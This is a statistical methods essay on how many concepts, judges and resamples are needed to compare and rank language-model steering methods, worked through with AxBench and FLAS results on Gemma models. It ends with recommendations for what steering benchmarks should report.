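That margin measures how well 100 concepts represent those particular 500. Each draw contains a fifth of the pool, which reduces the variance of its error by a fifth. The standard deviation across the 500 concepts is 0.221, so for a much larger pool the margin is 1.96 × 0.221/√100, or ±0.043.

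The paper also reports averages for five subsets of 100 concepts, which it describes as disjoint. The averages are 1.006, 1.023, 1.016, 1.010 and 0.994. Five disjoint subsets would together contain all 500 concepts, so the mean of their averages would equal the full set's average. But the mean is 1.010 and the full set's average is 1.003, a difference too large to be rounding error. The paper lists a different random seed for each subset, so they are probably five separate draws that share some concepts. Overlapping subsets tend to have more similar averages than disjoint ones, so the agreement between these five is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. The ±0.043 doesn't depend on the subsets.

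A margin of error of ±0.043 is small enough for some claims but not others. FLAS leads prompting by 0.253 on Gemma-2-2B, so 100 concepts are plenty. On Gemma-2-9B it leads by 0.022, which is only about half the margin of error if scores vary as much on that model. The error in the lead is larger than ±0.043 because prompting's average has its own error. Jin and colleagues took that average from earlier work, and AxBench's held-out list isn't public, so the two methods were probably tested on different concepts. The claim that FLAS consistently beats prompting is therefore well supported only on the smaller model.

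### Counting wins between two methods

The simplest way to compare two methods is to count the concepts on which each scores higher. A sign test then asks whether the split is more uneven than coin flips would produce. If one method truly wins on a share p of concepts, the number needed is approximately

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]²

This gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none.

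Wu and colleagues published each method's win rate against SAEs at each site:

| Method compared with SAEs | Site | Win rate | Concepts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 99.1% | 6 |
| ReFT-r1 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 85.2% | 14 |
| Difference-in-means | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 64.3% | 94 |
| Difference-in-means | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 55.2% | 724 |
| Difference-in-means | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 52.2% | 4,052 |

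(The paper's text gives higher average win rates for ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means than its table does. The table's averages match its own entries, so these calculations use the table.)

The formula is less accurate for small samples. For ReFT-r1, it gives 14 concepts, while an exact calculation gives 15. For prompting, it gives five, but a sign test at the 5% level needs at least six, because five wins out of five happen by chance too often.

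These calculations treat the observed win rates as the true ones. With 500 concepts, a win rate of 52.2% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The true rate could be 56.6%, which would take about 450 concepts to detect, or it could be 50%, in which case there would be no difference to detect. The estimate of 4,052 concepts is therefore a poor target for a new study, but it shows that AxBench's 500 concepts are too few to settle the comparison at layer 31.

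The calculations above assume there are no ties, which Wu and colleagues count as half a win and half a loss. The usual sign test drops ties, so each tie shrinks the sample. In an example from *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for surgeons, 30 of 50 patients improve, 15 get worse and five stay the same, which leaves a sample of 45.

Ties must be common on AxBench because so many scores are zero. The weakest method averages 0.008 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. A response's lowest nonzero score is 1, so with five responses per concept, this method can have scored above zero on at most 4% of concepts. Yet its win rate against SAEs is 34.0%. Nearly all of that must come from ties, which count as half a win, so it tied with SAEs on 60% to 68% of concepts, almost always because both scored zero.

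If difference-in-means and SAEs tied on half the concepts, a win rate of 52.2% would mean 27.2% wins and 22.8% losses. Difference-in-means would then win 54.4% of the untied concepts. Detecting that would take 1,012 untied concepts, or 2,024 concepts in total, about half the number in the table. The 724 would fall to 360. A pilot study should therefore report wins, losses and ties separately.

### Comparing two averages

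A sign test ignores how much a method wins by. To detect a difference in average scores, the researcher can use a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and K is the number of responses per concept from each method. The variances σ²(A) and σ²(B) measure the noise in a single response from each method. ω² is the variance across concepts of the true difference between the methods, so it measures the method-by-concept interaction for that pair. If a pilot study uses the same K, the whole bracket is the variance of the observed per-concept differences.

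The formula assumes that both methods are tested on the same concepts, which can greatly reduce the number of concepts needed. For the one-step and three-step versions of FLAS, the per-concept differences have a variance of 0.035. Testing the two versions on separate lists would raise the variance to 0.119, so each list would need more than three times as many concepts.

In the FLAS paper's ablations, which used 100 concepts, the four-step version scored 0.034 below the three-step version (95% interval for the difference: −0.070 to +0.002). Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take 227 concepts, so a non-significant result from 100 can't rule out a difference of a few hundredths. Jin and colleagues describe their non-significant differences as smaller than 0.01 and as null effects, but three of the six are larger than 0.01.

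The number of concepts needed to detect FLAS's 0.022 lead over prompting on Gemma-2-9B depends on how much that lead varies from concept to concept, which nobody has published. If the lead's standard deviation were 0.24, the same as for the difference between two FLAS versions at different layers, 934 concepts would have to be tested with both methods. If it were 0.6, more than 5,800 would be needed.

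Collecting more responses per concept helps when you can't add concepts. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and one answer per question from each model, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers per question wouldn't bring it below 6.6. Asking 1,980 different questions once each, which takes as many answers as asking 198 questions ten times, would reduce it to 4.2.

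*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured these sources of noise for many pairs of language models. Randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise to the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many answers reduces that to eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

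Most close variants of FLAS follow the same pattern, but methods as different as prompting and SAEs probably have a larger ω², which can be averaged out only by testing more concepts.

Published figures for the smallest detectable difference don't all mean the same thing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses a multiplier of 1.96, which gives the smallest observed difference that reaches significance. A test would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time. Miller uses a multiplier of 2.80, which gives 80% power but requires about twice as many concepts for the same difference.

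### Ranking many methods

Ranking several methods takes more concepts than comparing two, because each pair of methods is another chance for error. Five methods form ten pairs, and AxBench's twelve form 66. With 66 tests at the 5% level, a few differences would probably look significant even if all the methods were equally good.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, tests every pair and can apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The library can also calculate sample sizes, but its main formula is for right-or-wrong answers, so Miller's formula suits steering scores better.

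To plan for the correction, a researcher can use the strictest threshold for every pair. Suppose that five methods are each 0.10 apart and that the per-concept difference between any two has a standard deviation of 0.6:

- Separating one chosen pair of neighbours takes 283 concepts.
- Allowing for all ten pairs raises this to 480.
- Having at least an 80% chance of separating all four pairs of neighbours takes 714, because each pair then needs 95% power.

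The number of concepts needed for a complete ranking depends on the two methods with the closest scores. If two of the methods were only 0.02 apart, separating them would take 25 times as many concepts. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, AxBench's two ways of choosing SAE features differ by 0.003, so a complete ranking there is unrealistic. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found the same problem when ranking language models. Adjacent models in its top ten differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, and with one judge they would come out in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

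The rule based on Eρ² requires fewer concepts for the ranking as a whole, but a study can meet that number and still not tell the leading methods apart.

### Related concepts

The counts so far assume that each concept provides independent evidence. Two of the held-out concepts in the FLAS paper are "numbers and their related formatting in data representation" and "numerical references or identifiers". A method that does well on one will probably do well on the other, so the pair provides less evidence than two unrelated concepts would.

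The formula for judges with correlated errors applies here too. If concepts come in families of m, and the difference between two methods has a correlation of r within a family, n concepts are worth about

n/[1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. When r is 1, only the number of families matters. When r is 0, the grouping makes no difference.

Miller measured the effect of grouping on question-answering benchmarks by comparing ordinary standard errors with ones that account for it. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Its 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 710 independent ones. DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions. Grouping had little effect on RACE-H, another reading test, whose 3,498 questions were equivalent to about 2,900.

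These figures apply to one model's average. In a comparison of methods, r applies to the difference between them, so it could be lower. If 500 steering concepts came in families of ten, with the correlation of 0.28 that MGSM's figures imply, they would provide as much information as 142 independent concepts.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to the 113 probing datasets when comparing an ordinary SAE with one trained to keep information that linear probes can read. The study grouped the datasets into 60 families, averaged the results within each family, and resampled whole families 10,000 times. Resampling the datasets separately would have treated related datasets as independent evidence. With probes limited to five features, the new SAE's AUROC was 0.0039 lower than the ordinary SAE's (95% interval for the decrease, 0.0012 to 0.0069).

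The new SAE did better on 29 of the 60 families, so a sign test would not have detected a difference. The average still fell because the losses were larger than the gains. The study compared only one pair of trained SAEs, so the interval does not include variation from retraining.

When planning a study, it is best to list the families first and take one concept from each until the families run out. A pilot study that measures r, however, needs several concepts from the same family. Grouping the concepts is a judgement call, so the researcher should do it before seeing any scores.

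### Dividing a budget between concepts and judges

All the counts above apply to conclusions about one judge. For conclusions about judges in general, *Ask Which, Not How Good* recommends adding judges before adding more items once a benchmark has a modest number of items. On MT-Bench, scored by its own rules, two judges and 30 items reached an Eρ² of 0.75. With one judge, reaching 0.75 took 77 items, and no number of items was enough to reach 0.80.

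The best split between items and judges also depends on how many ratings are available. On MT-Bench, it was 30 items and four judges for 120 ratings per system, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. Having a judge rate the same item more than once was never worthwhile.

If only the total number of ratings is limited, the best ratio of concepts to judges equals the ratio of the method-by-concept variance component to the method-by-judge component. In the earlier rescoring example, these were 0.10 and 0.004, which gives 25 concepts per judge. With 400 ratings per method, four judges should therefore each rate the same 100 concepts. In a steering study, each new concept also requires new text and often training, so the best design would use fewer concepts and more judges than this ratio suggests. The best ratio for steering studies isn't known, because nobody has published the method-by-judge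 component for steering methods.

The paper's other recommendations vary in how well they suit steering:

- **Improve the scoring rules.** On the same MT-Bench material, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own rules, scale and reference answers reduced the judges needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 from 18 to three. A steering benchmark could test alternative rubrics on stored responses before paying for more concepts.
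- **Select items that separate the systems.** This is risky for steering. A list of concepts chosen because methods differ on them no longer represents the concepts in the claim, and it will tend to exaggerate the differences.

The paper also tested judges that compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Disagreement between judges about the systems almost disappeared, and one judge reached an Eρ² of 0.93 with 24 items. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each comparison has to run in both orders. On AxBench, direct comparison would break many ties at zero, but a judge choosing between two failed attempts might prefer the more fluent text.

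### Concept counts by goal

The counts in this table are for independent concepts and one judge. If the concepts are related, the number needed is 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. The rows on averages use FLAS's variances, and the comparisons have 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Goal | Assumption | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One method's average to within 0.10 | Ten prompts per concept | 23 |
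| One method's average to within 0.05 | Ten prompts per concept | 90 |
| One method's average to within 0.05 | One prompt per concept | 342 |
| One method's average to within 0.02 | Ten prompts per concept | 559 |
| Which of two methods wins more often, large gap | Win rate of 85.2%, no ties | 14 |
| Which of two methods wins more often, moderate gap | Win rate of 64.3%, no ties | 94 |
| Which of two methods wins more often, small gap | Win rate of 55.2%, no ties | 724 |
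| Which of two methods wins more often, small gap | Win rate of 55.2%, half of concepts tied | 360 |
| A difference of 0.05 between close variants | Per-concept differences have an SD of 0.24 | 181 |
| A difference of 0.10 between unlike methods | Per-concept differences have an SD of 0.6 | 283 |
| The full order of five methods, each 0.10 apart | Per-concept differences have an SD of 0.6 | 714 |

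## Checking whether a ranking would hold on other concepts, and what to report

After scoring the methods, an analyst can test their ranking by ranking them again on different parts of the concept list. This requires each method's score on each concept, but rarely any new text.

### Random halves

The simplest check is to split the concepts at random into two halves, rank the methods on each half, and correlate the two rankings. The result of one split could be due to chance, so the analyst repeats this about 1,000 times and averages the correlations. Related concepts should stay in the same half, because near-duplicates in both halves would inflate the correlation.

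A ranking based on half a list is noisier than one based on the whole list. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), uses the average correlation r between halves to estimate the correlation between two full-length lists. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used this procedure with 1,000 random splits of survey respondents. On its ideology measure, the two halves' rankings of the questions correlated at only 0.35, or 0.52 after correction. The paper notes that the formula is approximate for rank correlations.

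The rankings from the two halves should be compared with each other, not with the ranking from the full list. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) ranked ten language models on random halves of an 899-question test. The leader kept first place in 94% of draws, and the average Kendall's τ with the full ranking was 0.89, where τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Some of that agreement was guaranteed, because the full ranking included the questions in each half. The paper also warns that gaps below about two percentage points are too small to resolve, even though the overall ranking looks stable.

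*Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a ranking highly stable if the average τ between resampled lists is above 0.7, and moderately stable if it is from 0.5 to 0.7. This standard is too lenient for most claims about steering methods. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, and two lists can order eight of those pairs differently and still have a τ above 0.7.

### Resampling whole concepts

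The analyst can also use the bootstrap over concepts to find unstable pairs of methods, by ranking the methods in each resample and recording which pairs have changed places.

The paired t values that Jin and colleagues published for versions of FLAS are enough to estimate the result without the individual scores, if we treat the average differences as normally distributed. The main version takes three steps at layer 20, and the study had 100 concepts:

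| Version compared with the main one | Difference in average | Paired t | Order reverses, drawing 100 concepts | Order reverses, drawing 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | −0.178 | −9.56 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Two steps | −0.045 | −2.59 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Four steps | −0.034 | −1.86 | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Layer 10 | +0.029 | +1.22 | 11% | 19% |
| Five steps | −0.004 | −0.23 | 41% | 44% |

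The last column is included because the ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gap between two methods as the true one, so it overstates how reliably one leads when the gap is small. Suppose two methods are equally good, but one leads by one standard error through luck. That method will stay ahead in 84% of full-size resamples, although it would lead on a new list of concepts only half the time.

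Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *SOTA or Luck?* by drawing fewer items, usually N to the power 0.9. For 500 concepts that is 268, and the lucky method would stay ahead in 77% of resamples. If we draw exactly half the concepts and know nothing else about the two methods, the share of resamples that reverse their order is roughly the chance that a new list of the original length would reverse it.

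The team applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry did in 26.4%. The leading group contained thirteen entries, and the benchmark results were not enough to determine their order.

When scores are noisy, the top method's score also tends to be too high, because the leader is likely to have been lucky. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for this was 0.9 percentage points, larger than the median gain of 0.8 points when a new leader broke the record in 2025. A simple remedy is to pick the best method using half the concepts and report its score on the other half. This split matters most when researchers try many versions of their own method and publish the best.

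### Leaving out one type of concept

An analyst can check whether a ranking depends on the mixture of concepts by removing one type of concept at a time. Random resampling can't show this because it keeps the mixture roughly the same.

In SteerEval's results for Gemma-2-9B, RePS outscores difference-in-means 2.56 to 1.98 over all three levels of concept. Without level 3, which asks for specific pieces of text, difference-in-means leads 2.93 to 2.87. That small lead could be chance, but RePS no longer has a large lead, so the claim that it steers better depends on the level 3 concepts, which are a third of the list. Prompting without examples stays ahead of both methods whichever level the analyst removes.

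Level of detail is worth including among the types in other studies too. Robertson and colleagues cite work by Bas and Novak in which abstract concepts were often easier to steer than very specific ones. AxBench's concepts also have labels for text, mathematics and code. The check covers only types already on the list, so it can't predict results for a new type.

### Choosing the steering strength again

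Researchers would have to choose the steering strengths again for a new list of concepts. Resampling the finished scores does not account for the error from that choice.

In each resample of AxBench's data, researchers can randomly re-split a concept's ten instructions into two halves, choose the steering strength on one half and take the score from the other.

For each method, Yang and colleagues use the strength with the best average score on the same concepts they evaluate. They acknowledge that this could make the results somewhat optimistic. It could also favour methods with more strengths to choose from, since they tried 14 for difference-in-means, five for FLAS and only one for prompting. To remove this advantage, an analyst can choose the strength on the concepts drawn in a resample and score the method on the rest. A full-size bootstrap leaves about 37% of concepts for scoring. An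 analyst using random halves can choose the strength on one half and score the method on the other.

The same applies to any other setting that researchers tune on the scores, such as the layer.

### What counts as failure

The researcher should fix the limits before looking at the results. These are reasonable ones for a claim that method A beats method B:

- The two halves disagree about the order in more than 5% of random splits, or the order reverses in more than 2.5% of full-size resamples. With many concepts, both limits are nearly equivalent to a paired test at the 5% level. For half-size resamples, the matching limit is about 8%.
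- Removing one type of concept reverses the order. The claim then has to name the types it covers.
- The result passes with the original steering strengths but not when each resample chooses them again.

FLAS with two steps is worse than the main version by the first limit, but the comparison with four steps does not pass. A complete ranking needs every neighbouring pair to pass a stricter limit that accounts for the number of pairs. If some pairs fail, it is better to report groups of methods than an exact order.

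### AxBench's score table as a G-study

The individual scores are not always available, but published averages can support a small G-study. Wu and colleagues give an average for each method at each of AxBench's four sites. Leaving out full finetuning, which they tested only on the smaller model, gives a complete table of 11 methods:

| Method | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | Average |
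| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
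| LAT | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

LoReFT finetunes a model by learning small changes to its activations. LAT is similar to PCA but finds the main direction among differences between pairs of activations. The supervised steering vector is trained to make the example responses more probable.

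Methods are the object of measurement and sites are the only facet, so the calculation is the same as for one judge and one score per combination:

| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | 0.3665 | 0.0902 | 94% |
| Site | 0.0103 | 0.0004 | Under 1% |
| Method by site, with residual | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 6% |

Eρ² is 0.0902 ÷ (0.0902 + 0.0057) = 0.94 for a ranking from one site and 0.98 for the average over all four. The concept list changes along with the site, so these figures don't isolate the effect of new concepts.

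The coefficient is high mainly because the methods fall into two groups. The top four methods average between 0.54 and 0.89, and the other seven average between 0.03 and 0.24. Almost any site would therefore separate the two groups. For the top four alone, Eρ² falls to 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.96.

Prompting and LoReFT are nearly level on the smaller model, where LoReFT leads by 0.003 at layer 10 and prompting leads by 0.009 at layer 20. On the larger model, prompting leads by 0.298 and 0.308. Prompting's average lead across both models is 0.153, which is far from the result on either one. Prompting accounts for about 65% of the interaction in the whole table, mainly because it improves on the larger model.

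Only five of the 55 pairs change order between sites, and the average τ between two sites' rankings is 0.91. But all five are among the ten neighbouring pairs in the average ranking, so half of the neighbouring pairs have no consistent order across the four sites, despite a coefficient of 0.94. The five are prompting and LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1, the two SAE versions, LAT and PCA, and PCA and the probe. The table strongly supports the claim that prompting steers better than SAEs on Gemma models with concepts like these. Someone choosing between prompting and LoReFT should look only at results for the model they plan to use, or test both on it.

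### FLAS and prompting

FLAS leads prompting by 0.253 on Gemma-2-2B but by only 0.022 on Gemma-2-9B. We can use this lead to illustrate how to check a claim when the two methods' scores come from different papers.

The prompting scores come from *HyperSteer*, in which Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce steering vectors from written descriptions of concepts. They tested prompting on their own list of 500 held-out concepts. Without matched scores, an analyst can't compare the two methods concept by concept, so the error in the lead includes the full error of both averages.

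FLAS's average on the 2B model has a standard error of 0.241/√100 = 0.024. Jin and colleagues don't give the spread for the 9B model, so we use the 2B spread for both. Prompting doesn't depend on the layer, so we can compare its averages on three lists of 500 concepts. They are 0.698, 0.731 and 0.762 on the 2B model and 1.072, 1.075 and 1.091 on the 9B model. Their standard deviations are 0.032 and 0.010, which are rough estimates because there are only three lists.

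| Model | FLAS | Prompting | Lead | Standard error of the lead | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.015 | 0.762 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.113 | 1.091 | 0.022 | 0.026 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

The lead on the 2B model is far too large to come from which concepts each team happened to draw. Even if prompting's scores varied across concepts as much as the 0-to-2 scale allows, the lead would be five times its standard error. The lead on the 9B model is smaller than its standard error. Prompting's own average on that model differs by 0.016, nearly three-quarters of the lead, between the list Sun and colleagues held out and AxBench's layer 20 list.

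On the 9B model, FLAS leads by 0.110 on concepts from its training set, or about four standard errors. The doubt is therefore about whether it also leads on new concepts.

These errors also don't account for differences in procedure. Jin and colleagues allowed responses of up to 256 tokens. Sun and colleagues built on AxBench's code, and AxBench's limit is 128 tokens. If Sun and colleagues kept that limit, FLAS's responses could be longer and had more room to include a concept, which could have raised its score.

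Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same 50 concepts and found the opposite order. In English, prompting raised the overall score more than FLAS did, by 0.844 versus 0.615 on the 2B model and 1.028 versus 0.854 on the 9B model. FLAS brought out the concepts more strongly on both models, but its answers were less relevant to the instructions.

Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of about 16,000 and used a different model to write the training examples and the steering prompts, so their result doesn't refute the original one. In Jin and colleagues' own experiments, FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting on the 2B model. Anyone who claims that FLAS beats prompting should therefore report how many concepts FLAS was trained on.

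Jin and colleagues published their concept lists, so anyone could run prompting on the same concepts and restore the paired comparison. But even all 500 of their held-out concepts might be too few to detect a lead of 0.022 on the 9B model.

### When rankings fail

Rankings can fail for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same study:

| Reason | Sign in the data | Example | Remedy |
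| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close averages | The pair often changes places in resamples | Two SAE versions 0.003 apart on AxBench | Report a tie, or test more concepts if the difference matters |
| Strong method-by-concept interaction | The lead varies widely between concepts, beyond response noise, and each method wins on many | RePS and difference-in-means on SteerEval | Test more concepts and report results by type |
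| Few or similar concepts | Wide intervals, which grow when the analyst resamples families | Number formatting and numerical references on one list | Add new families, not more members of the same ones |
| A new kind of concept | No sign within one list; results by type may give a warning | SAEs on Stack Exchange topics | Run the same methods on a second list, or narrow the claim |
| A new model | The lead changes between models | Prompting and LoReFT on the two Gemma models | Test on the model in question, or limit the claim to the tested models |

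Testing more concepts from the same list helps with the first two problems but does little about the others. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking, and only rescoring the text with a different judge will show whether it does.

### What to report

Error bars often cover less than readers assume. Messing found that three of six widely used benchmarks reported the error from sampling items, and none reported the error from prompt wording or temperature. In a study of political ideology ratings, nominal 95% intervals that ignored such choices contained the true value only 49% of the time.

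A steering or interpretability benchmark should report:

- The concepts, instructions, models and judges that the conclusion covers, and which of these the analysis treats as fixed.
- Where the concept list came from, how the researchers sampled it, which concepts they dropped and why, and which ones belong to the same family or type.
- Every method's score on every concept, in a file that others can download. The most useful version has a row for each response, with its instruction, steering strength, judge and separate ratings. Readers can then repeat all of the checks and combine the results with their own.
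- How the researchers chose the layer and strength, and how many settings they tried for each method. In one of Messing's simulations, trying ten configurations and publishing the best raised the score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- The variance components with their intervals, the number of levels of each facet, and any negative estimates.
- For each comparison in the conclusions, the average difference, an interval from resampling whole concepts, and the numbers of wins, losses and ties.
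- How often neighbouring methods change places in resamples, and the ranking without each type of concept.
- Which scores come from earlier papers, and whether those papers used the same concepts, response length and judge.
- What a second judge and a second model did to the ranking, or a statement that nobody tested this.

Per-concept scores are the most important item, because readers can calculate most of the statistics from them but can't recover them from averages.

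The claim can still fit in one sentence, which for one of AxBench's clearest results could be: "On 500 concepts sampled from automatic feature labels for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with Alpaca-Eval instructions and gpt-4o-mini as the judge, prompting outscored SAE steering by 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 2 and won on 99.1% of concepts, counting ties as half (95% interval 97.8% to 99.6%); we expect this to hold for other labels from the same source, but have not tested other kinds of concepts or other judges."
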